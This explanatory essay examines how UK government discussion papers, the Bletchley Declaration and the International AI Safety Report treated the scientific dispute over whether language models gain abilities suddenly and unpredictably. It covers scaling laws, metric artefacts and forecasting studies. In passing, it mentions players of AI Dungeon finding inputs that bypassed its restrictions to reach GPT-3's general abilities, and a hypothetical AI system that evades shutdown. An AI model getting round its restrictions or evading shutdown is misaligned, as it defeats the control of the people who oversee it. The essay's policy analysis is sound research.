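# How government and international AI reports treated emergent and unpredictable capabilities

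## Do language models gain abilities suddenly? The two papers behind the debate

Most researchers call an ability of a large language model emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Some add that it must appear abruptly or without warning. The idea began to matter to governments in 2023, when official reports on the risks of the most capable AI models started to appear. Policymakers needed to know whether anyone could predict the abilities of a model much larger than any yet trained. The reports draw on the debate between two academic papers, one from 2022 and one from 2023, that seemed to give opposite answers.

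### Training loss and scaling laws

A language model works by next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Training loss measures the remaining error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11. Developers average this loss over very large amounts of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

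*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's average loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computing power increase, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For model size, the loss is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Developers can use formulas like this, known as scaling laws, to estimate the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones.

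A scaling law of this kind describes aggregate performance, but a policymaker worried about misuse wants to know about one specific task, where performance is much less regular. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites figures on three-digit addition from earlier work by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

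### The case for sudden gains

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered many such cases from published results. They call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing until the model reaches some critical scale, then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted the gain.

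"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots performance on eight tasks across five model families (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM), measuring scale by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3's accuracy stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's until about 10^23 (68 billion). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Some techniques showed the same pattern. For example, prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

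The most telling case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell what a word means in a given sentence. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that redesign, so they had drawn the wrong conclusion from the earlier scores.

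Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 language tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also anticipated the main objection, that a test which gives credit only for a perfect answer may hide gradual improvement. It examined six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. But it treated this explanation as incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require long answers, and the loss curves did not show at what scale a score would rise sharply.

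### The case that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made that objection their central explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, posted in April 2023. The paper later won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Their argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. Then p, the probability of getting one token right, rises smoothly too, because p is e raised to the power of minus the loss. Now suppose the test demands an answer of k tokens and gives credit only if all of them are correct. If errors are independent, the score is roughly p^k. Take an answer ten tokens long:

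| Chance of getting each token right | Expected correct tokens, out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | about 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 7 | about 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | about 0.90 |

The expected number of correct tokens rises evenly with per-token accuracy, but the exact-match score does not. For a ten-token answer, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct tokens and less than three percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds two more tokens and about 32 points. This apparent jump is a metric artefact, which comes from applying an all-or-nothing score to an ability that improves smoothly.

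Small test sets and gaps between model sizes also make it harder to tell whether an ability appeared suddenly. A model with a true score of 0.001 will most likely get nothing right on a hundred questions, so it will seem unable to do the task at all. The addition figures above include no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they don't show how steeply scores rose in between.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but it gives curves much like the published ones. They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add,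 delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

They also surveyed BIG-Bench and found that at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of an emergent ability. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This partly answers the point about classification tasks, since the probability of the correct option can rise for a long time before it overtakes the others. LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappeared when they re-scored the tasks with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves.

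Last, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden gains. A family of small networks that read handwritten digits improved smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the same family seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They got similar results with networks that reconstruct photographs and with transformers (the design behind language models) that classify handwritten characters. The experiments prove that a metric is enough to create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

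In its limitations section, the paper denies suggesting that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and says only that some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in a publicity article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. He suggested that the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models could perhaps be put "to bed".

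Berti and colleagues object to some of the details. They argue that edit distance may be a poor guide to arithmetic skill, because a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 is one edit away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They also point to tasks, including French-to-English translation, where performance jumped under metrics that give partial credit. The translation example is weaker than it looks because it used a score called BLEU, which Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation reacts sharply to small changes in the error rate.

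### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

The mathematical argument assumes that loss on one kind of exam question falls as smoothly as loss averaged over all kinds of text. Scaling laws describe only the average, so they do not guarantee this, and re-scoring old results cannot fully test it.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, did 28 smaller training runs, and compared training loss with performance on 12 tests. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and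 then began to rise.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score improved a little before that point, but it was no better than a model could get by giving all four options equal probability. So the metric does not explain these thresholds. The curve bends sharply at the threshold and then climbs gradually rather than jumping, but a forecaster with data only from before the bend would have had no sign of the climb. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their data and tokenizer and does not apply to other models.

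Chance can also produce a sudden jump on a scaling graph. Most of these graphs show only one training run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. A graph with one run per size can still jump when a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size.

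To get closer to real language models, they took Qwen2.5, an openly available family, reset its final layers to random values and continued training, with 80 runs for each data mixture. When 10% of the data came from MMLU training questions, runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached or passed the guessing baseline. The split persisted when they measured loss instead of accuracy, which is good evidence that it was not purely an artefact of the metric. But the ability was modest, since much of the difference between the clusters was whether a model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all.

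Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps within single training runs. They followed ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Each answer was a single token, so errors could not compound over a long answer. The probability the model gave the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, at a different point in each run. Larger models jumped earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the gain. The models were tiny and the tasks easy, but the researchers identified a mechanism behind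 the jumps.

Other evidence points towards gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models on public leaderboards, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This can be compatible with the random-seed results, because averaging over many models smooths out jumps that happen at different points in each. In their survey, Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics remove some jumps but not others, and that a benchmark curve alone cannot settle whether something inside the model has reorganised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reaches much the same view. On present evidence, it is hard to defend either the claim that sudden gains are typical or the claim that they are all illusions.

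### Sudden, unforecast or discovered late

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different claims as one.

A gain is sudden if the performance curve stays near chance over a range of scales and then rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues directly address the claim that language models gain abilities this way, and their explanation is convincing for many published examples.

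An unforecast capability is one that developers could not predict before training. Wei and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a consequence of sudden gains, but either can occur without the other. In the ten-token example, someone who knew the trend in per-token accuracy could predict when the exact-match score would rise sharply. An ability might also improve slowly through several generations of models and still surprise everyone because nobody had thought to test for it. A continuous metric helps developers forecast an ability only if they have already chosen the task and the trend on that task continues. Du and colleagues' exam results show that the trend may not continue. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores of existing models is also much easier than predicting the next model's score, which researchers have since attempted for specific abilities. The argument from metrics therefore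 only partly addresses the claim that new abilities are unpredictable.

A late-discovered capability is one that a model already had but that people found only after testing or release. For example, Wei and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning without worked examples among the abilities of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and credit it to a paper from 2022. Re-scoring a benchmark would not have revealed this ability sooner, because nobody had yet tried the prompt that elicits it.

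## The UK government's discussion paper of October 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper about what the most advanced AI models can do, how they might improve and what risks they pose. The government released it on 25 October 2023 to inform discussions at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park a week later. The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In 2023 that mainly meant large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

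Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the researchers Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano. According to the acknowledgements, the paper represents neither their views nor government policy.

### From predictable loss to unpredictable abilities

The argument about unforeseen abilities takes up only a few paragraphs. It begins with the scaling laws that link computing power and data to loss (a measure of prediction error), for which the government cited Kaplan and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The government did not claim to know how long the trend would last. It treated next-word prediction as an indicator of other skills, because a model that is extremely good at predicting code and mathematics is also more likely to be good at programming puzzles and maths problems.

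The discussion paper then states that scores averaged over many tasks improve "fairly predictably" with scale. It includes a graph from a 2023 paper by Owen that shows results on BIG-Bench and MMLU rising with training compute. MMLU is an awkward example because Wei and colleagues list it among their emergent abilities. Both descriptions can be right, since a score may stay at the level of guessing in small models and follow a regular trend once it rises above that level. But averaging over MMLU's 57 subjects does not guarantee that the trend will be visible in small models.

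The UK government wrote that improvements on particular real-world problems are much harder to predict than improvements in average performance. Developers had often failed to anticipate before training what their models could do, and in many cases users discovered an ability only after release. Some models had shown no improvement up to a certain scale and then improved suddenly, "though the interpretation of these examples is contested". The government concluded that, "in any case", it was not yet possible to forecast reliably which new abilities a model would gain from more compute and data.

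### What the citations support

Footnote 84 cites Wei and colleagues for the examples of capabilities appearing suddenly, and footnote 85 cites Schaeffer and colleagues for the dispute. The text gives each side one clause, but the paper illustrates only Wei's side. Figure 7 reproduces Wei's graphs, in which performance stays flat and then rises sharply, under a caption saying that individual capabilities "may appear suddenly or unexpectedly" as compute increases. It includes no graph from Schaeffer, although Schaeffer's paper has clearly suitable ones for comparison, which show the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers scored in two ways. The main text doesn't explain what the dispute is about, so a minister would have to look up footnote 85 to find out.

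The wording also overstates what Wei and colleagues found. The government described models "not showing any signs of improvement" before the jump, but Wei and colleagues had found that the loss improved in some small models whose scores had not.

This matters less than it might, because the claim about suddenness appears only in this passage and its figure. Neither the chapter's summary nor the paper's conclusion mentions a jump at a particular scale. The summary says only that unexpected new capabilities may emerge, and the conclusion says that we cannot predict which ones.

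A later chapter cites Wei and colleagues again, but their work fits less well there. The government argued that developers understand little of the mechanisms inside their models, which makes a model's behaviour hard to change and even harder to predict. Footnote 119 gives four sources for this, including Wei and colleagues, who compared test scores across model sizes and did not look inside the models. Their results support the statement that some abilities were hard to predict, but give no evidence that poor knowledge of the mechanisms was the reason. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a given jump, the reason was a coarse score, and a finer one would have been enough to see the ability coming. The government did not repeat here that the examples are disputed.

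Footnote 48 is a mistake. It cites *The Reversal Curse* to support the claim that researchers and users "frequently uncover surprising capabilities" that pre-release tests had missed. The subtitle of that 2023 paper reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This failure may be surprising, but it is not a capability. Footnote 60 correctly cites the same paper as evidence that models sometimes fail to apply information from their training data in very basic ways.

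### Does "in any case" hold?

The phrase "in any case" means that the conclusion about prediction is meant to hold whoever is right about sudden gains. If Wei and colleagues are right, the conclusion follows because the scores of smaller models don't show that a gain is coming. It is harder to defend if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every published jump.

A developer could then pick a task in advance, measure it with a continuous score and follow a smooth trend. This would make prediction easier, but small forecast errors would still matter. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and the developer forecasts 90% accuracy per token, give or take five percentage points. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer could range from about 20%, where the model usually fails, to about 60%, where it usually succeeds.

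The government's sentence is also about *which* new capabilities a model will gain, and a better metric helps only with tasks somebody has already thought to measure. The inference therefore holds for the open-ended question of what capabilities will appear, even if every jump was a metric artefact. It is much less secure for a single task the developer has chosen in advance, where Schaeffer's argument gives some reason for optimism about prediction.

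The evidence is the weaker point. The paper gives no footnote for the "in any case" sentence or for the sentence about abilities that developers had not anticipated and users found after release. The second sentence is the main support for the conclusion once the sudden examples are set aside. If users were surprised by what a finished model could do, its developers had probably not forecast it either. A few well-documented cases would therefore have supported the conclusion without Wei's graphs, but the paper gives none at this point.

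### Abilities that tests miss

In a separate section, the UK government argued that frontier models could be more capable than evaluations indicate. This claim is about what people can get existing models to do, so it does not depend on what happens when developers train larger ones.

The simplest way to improve a model's performance is to write a better prompt, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. People can also give a model tools, such as a web browser or a calculator, or use a scaffold, a program that prompts the model to make a plan and carry it out one step at a time. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, can improve performance in one field at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Several AI systems can also work together on a task.

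A better prompt lets users discover something a model could already do, while tools and fine-tuning may add an ability it did not have. The government's example is a model that gains the ability to manipulate physical systems directly. Either way, a regulator cannot use a test before release to establish the most that a model will ever be able to do. These improvements also need little computing power, so anyone with easy access to a trained model could make them cheaply.

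### From unpredictability to policy

The discussion paper mainly recommends more research. In the introduction, the government says that it believes more research into AI risk is needed and that the paper explains why. In the conclusion, it says that the risks require this research "regardless of likelihood". The government did not use unpredictability to argue for a licensing system or a pause.

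The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote after consulting more than 50 experts, discusses emergence at greater length and more sceptically than the discussion paper. The government published both documents on the same day for the same summit, and both call emergence "contested", but they cite different critics. The annex cites *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues, and *The Reversal Curse*. On this view, apparently new abilities may not really be new, because they may come from models following instructions or matching patterns in their training data. Schaeffer and colleagues, whom the annex does not cite in its discussion of the debate, instead question whether the jump in ability is real.

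The annex also makes a weaker argument about prediction than the main paper does. It says that detailed predictions will be difficult so long as many experts interpret new capabilities as emerging with scale, but experts' interpretations don't affect how hard a capability is to predict. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government later added to the discussion paper as Annex C, repeats much of the earlier text in a box headed "Emergence: a disputed paradigm". But it says that detailed predictions will be challenging while it "remains plausible" that unexpected capabilities could emerge in bigger models. This is a better argument because it depends only on a possibility that had not been ruled out.

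On policy, the UK government's Annex A is more specific than the main paper. It warns that risky capabilities could outpace the measures meant to contain them if they develop quickly or unexpectedly. It also observes that traditional prohibitions work less well against capabilities that emerge than against those that are designed. A law can forbid a company to build a system that evades shutdown, for instance, but it is harder to forbid an unintended ability that appears as a by-product of general training. However, the annex calls a focus on unpredictable future risks "inefficient" if it comes at the expense of clear near-term ones, and points out that a new capability creates a new risk only if the strategies for managing it also fail.

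GO-Science then used the uncertainty to build five scenarios for 2030. It left out new government interventions so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several AI systems with other software in the late 2020s and produce highly autonomous agents, and the pace of change takes many people by surprise. The big companies, meanwhile, have concentrated on adding compute and data. Even in this scenario, the breakthrough comes from combining systems rather than from a larger model crossing a threshold.

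### What the government suggested to developers

Before the summit, the UK government also published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which advises AI companies on nine groups of safety practices, some already in use and others still under discussion. The government presented these as options and stressed that it was not requiring any particular combination.

Several of the practices address capabilities that a developer might not foresee. Before training a model, a developer would test earlier or similar ones to see how dangerous capabilities grow with size. It would tell the relevant authorities which dangerous capabilities it expected, and give them evidence from small models that the full training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. During training it would test the model at set checkpoints, partly to find errors in its predictions, and report any emergent dangerous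 capabilities and "whether these were expected". After release it would keep testing at regular intervals, because new capabilities might still be discovered.

The UK government asked for forecasts of what larger models would do, but treated them as provisional because such predictions may be unreliable. It suggested that developers define risk thresholds, which are results that trigger particular safeguards. Some thresholds would be set deliberately low so that a model does not "overshoot" the most worrying level before the safeguards are in place. The government warned that even safeguards agreed in advance might prove insufficient because capabilities advance unpredictably. It also advised developers not to rely solely on predefined tests, and to take account of unexpected observations from more exploratory work.

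The dispute between Wei and Schaeffer has practical consequences here, although these recommendations do not mention it. A low threshold helps only if a test catches the model between that threshold and the dangerous level. If an ability jumps between two checkpoints, the model may pass both levels before anyone tests it. The choice of score also affects the evidence from small models. An exact-match test might show no ability where a continuous measure would show steady improvement, and a developer using the exact-match test could honestly report that there was nothing to worry about. The recommendations do not say which kind of score to use.

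The countries at the summit agreed a much more general text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They affirmed that those developing unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they intend to track and reduce "potentially harmful capabilities and the associated effects that may emerge". "Emerge" has its everyday meaning here. It covers an ability that improves gradually, or one that users find a year after release, as well as a sudden gain, so governments could sign the declaration without taking a side on Wei's graphs. The declaration did not give them an agreed account of the evidence, which the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley was meant to provide.

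## The International AI Safety Report, from the 2024 interim edition to the 2025 edition

At the Bletchley summit, 30 countries agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, and its AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat. In May 2024, Bengio's team published an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), for a second summit in Seoul. The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris.

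Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition and 96 to the full one. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel, which the OECD later joined, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The UK government stresses in its summary of the International AI Safety Report that the report contains no policy recommendations. Both editions are about "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

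Rishi Bommasani, a writer on both editions, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to both, had co-written Wei's paper on emergent abilities. Neither Schaeffer nor his two co-authors on the "mirage" paper worked on either edition. Even so, the interim edition gave their argument more space than the UK government had.

### The interim edition

The passage on emergence, in section 2.3.2, begins with scaling laws and the steady rise of average scores, much as the UK government's paper did. It then says it is unclear whether anyone can reliably predict, far in advance, if and when a specific capability will appear. It refers to "many documented examples" of capabilities that appear at a certain scale, sometimes suddenly, and cites four papers: Wei's, Du's, a 2023 paper by Biderman and colleagues on how models memorise text, and one from the AI company Anthropic.

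*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, explains how specific abilities can appear abruptly while a model's average performance improves smoothly. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in ten thousand of the text. If the model's probability for the correct token rises from 10% to 74%, the average loss falls by only about 0.0002. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which varies much more from day to day than from one season's average to the next.

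Besides arithmetic and MMLU, their examples include a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

Ganguli and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on sudden jumps in capability. A language model accepts any text as input, so some of its abilities stay unknown until someone happens to enter the right prompt. For example, the fantasy role-playing game AI Dungeon ran on a specially trained version of GPT-3, and players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, giving them backdoor access to GPT-3's general abilities. This is good evidence for a warning about late-discovered capabilities, whether or not one accepts Wei's graphs. But the interim report cites the paper in this passage only for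 capabilities that appear with scale.

The report concludes from these sources that new capabilities, including harmful ones, "may emerge unexpectedly". Its next paragraph gives Schaeffer's argument that some of these capabilities appear more gradually and predictably on linear or continuous metrics, so those that now seem sudden may turn out to be predictable further in advance. The report leaves open whether anyone will be able to predict what new models can do, and how far ahead.

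Unlike the UK government, the International AI Safety Report explains what the dispute is about. But it leaves out the best reply to Schaeffer, which is that Du and colleagues still found thresholds when they used continuous metrics. The interim edition cites their work only as a source of examples.

The passage ends with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. For instance, a larger model asked to finish a well-known phrase with a new ending is more likely to repeat the ending it has memorised. Some of these declines reverse at still larger scales. Forecasts can therefore be wrong even when the metric is smooth, because the trend can change direction.

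### What changed in the 2025 edition

Section 1.3.2 of the 2025 International AI Safety Report omits the interim edition's paragraphs on Schaeffer's work and on inverse scaling. It also omits the sentence about harmful capabilities emerging unexpectedly, so the cuts did not all favour one side. The remaining claim is slightly firmer, with the emergence of these capabilities changed from "may be" to "is often" hard to predict in advance. Bengio's foreword mentions work to improve the scientific rigour of every section but does not discuss this change.

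The report still cites Schaeffer's 2023 "mirage" paper (reference 176), together with a 2024 paper by Ruan and colleagues (reference 177), for the statement that recent research has made "some progress" in predicting emergent capabilities. This is an odd use of the "mirage" paper, which mostly re-scored the outputs of existing models and did not forecast the performance of a later one. The passage never mentions metrics, so a reader can't tell how Schaeffer's paper relates to prediction.

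The 2025 edition cites references 170 to 175 for the claim that capabilities appear at a certain scale. Four of these (Biderman, Ganguli, Du and Wei) are also the interim edition's sources. The two additions are Sara Hooker's 2024 paper on the limits of using compute thresholds to govern AI and a 2024 paper by Gadre and colleagues. Gadre's paper seems misplaced. Its main finding on this subject is that scores averaged over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than scores on single tasks, which better supports the passage's opening statement that aggregate capabilities improve predictably.

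The 2025 International AI Safety Report keeps the interim edition's example that models of a certain size can add large numbers accurately when they work step by step. It removes Schaeffer's objection, although his explanation works best for arithmetic scored by exact match, which makes this example the most open to it.

The International AI Safety Report presents the remaining debate as one about whether capabilities "can be called 'emergent'". Some definitions require a capability to appear suddenly or unpredictably, which the report notes "is not always the case". Others require only that it appears as models grow, without anyone designing it. The report is right that people disagree about what the word means. But a regulator who settled on a definition would still need to know whether a particular jump disappears under another metric and whether anyone could have forecast it, and both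 are empirical questions.

The glossary defines emergent behaviour more broadly still, as the ability of AI systems to act in ways that developers or users did not explicitly program or intend. This definition does not mention scale or suddenness. Nobody programs a language model to translate French, so translation would count even if it improved smoothly and developers had forecast every score. Emergence in this sense is common and often harmless, and it exists regardless of who is right in the dispute between Wei and Schaeffer.

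### How far ahead can researchers forecast?

Reference 177 is a forecasting study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). In it, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried to predict how stronger models would do on a task from the results of weaker ones. Hashimoto also co-wrote Wei's paper.

The study began with the scores of 77 publicly available models, from 21 families, on standard tests, including tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers per model can summarise most of the results. One number captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three captured about 97%. Within a family of models trained in a similar way, the first of these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

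To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

accuracy ≈ σ(w·S + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here S stands for a model's three summary numbers, while w and b are constants that they estimated from weaker models' results on the task. Equal steps in the quantity inside the brackets produce very unequal steps in accuracy:

| w·S + b | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
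| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

A researcher who tested only the models at −4 and 2 would see accuracy jump from 2% to 88%. Adding the models in between would show a smooth curve. Ruan and colleagues think some published jumps look abrupt because the original graphs had very few points.

For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations), and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. The forecasts were accurate, and often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, using data from models that were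 only slightly better than chance. The error, measured as the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores on a scale from 0 to 1, was much lower than when they extrapolated from training compute alone.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. By 1 September they had 20 new models to check the curves against, including Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. The curves extrapolated well to these models too.

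So the method extrapolated to much more capable models, but this test covered only about four months. The method also requires S, which a developer can't measure before training because it comes from running the standard tests on the finished model. Ruan and colleagues later revised the paper to clarify that they predict from benchmark scores, not training compute. A developer could estimate S from the compute it plans to use, but this would add a second extrapolation and assume that the rest of the training recipe stays much the same.

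"Some progress" is therefore a fair description. Researchers could use a new model's ordinary test scores to predict how it would do on certain tasks they had already tried on weaker models. This could help a regulator decide which tests to run before release, but it does not predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

In June 2024, about six months before the 2025 edition was finished, Schaeffer published less encouraging results with both of his "mirage" co-authors and six other researchers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied multiple-choice benchmarks using five model families. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely models' scores tracked their training compute.

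On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge benchmark, the researchers started with the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Its correlation with compute was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. But a multiple-choice score depends on how the correct option compares with the others. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

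Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 40%. If the other three get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets the whole 60%, it answers wrongly. A forecaster who knows only the 40% figure can't tell which will happen. Averaging over many questions does not solve this, because shifts in probability between wrong answers don't reliably cancel out.

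These results weaken the hope in the interim edition that a different metric would make capabilities predictable. The Brier score, a continuous metric that had removed apparent jumps in the "mirage" paper, did not restore predictability here. The log probability of the correct answer was predictable, but it does not show whether the model will choose that answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option. They found early signs that this might work, although for any given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

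Their results are compatible with Ruan's, because both groups found that training compute alone poorly predicts performance on a specific test. Ruan's group predicted it better by using a model's other scores. In this passage, the 2025 report should have cited Schaeffer's newer paper, which deals directly with prediction and helps show how limited the progress was.

Later research identified chance as another difficulty in forecasting capabilities. Zhao and colleagues (2026), working with small models, found that training runs of the same size could differ in whether they learned a task. If large models behave the same way, a forecaster could correctly predict the share of successful runs and still be wrong about the single run that a company pays for.

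### A surprise before publication

The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note at the front. He wrote that o3 was significantly stronger than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of these tests, it outperformed many, but not all, human experts.

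A chart in the note shows the best scores from June 2023 to December 2024 on tests including FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), SWE-bench (real software engineering problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning). Bengio singled out the abstract reasoning result as a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. The main text of the International AI Safety Report had already listed ARC among the difficult reasoning tests on which AI systems had performed well. Opinion was apparently shifting before o3, but the writers did not foresee its result.

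Bengio and many of his colleagues had not forecast o3's performance, though OpenAI's own researchers may have expected it. The chart does not help decide between Wei and Schaeffer, because it plots scores against dates, and successive models differ in their training, the software around them and how much computing power they used to answer each question.

The last of these matters most here. Bengio took the results as a sign that inference-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each problem when a model is used, may overcome earlier limitations. As a simplified example of how large the effect can be, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a program can check the answers. The chance of at least one correct solution after n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100, with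 no change to the model. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that came before o3, instead wrote out long chains of thought before answering, but it too could do better with more computation per question.

Wei and Schaeffer both plotted performance against model size or training compute. Such a graph normally has one point for each model, but a model that can use more computation when answering has a range of possible scores. A smooth metric on the vertical axis does not help if the horizontal axis leaves out that computation. The forecasts by Ruan and colleagues have a similar gap. They covered step-by-step prompting and a method that combines five attempts at an answer, but left more intensive computation when answering for future work.

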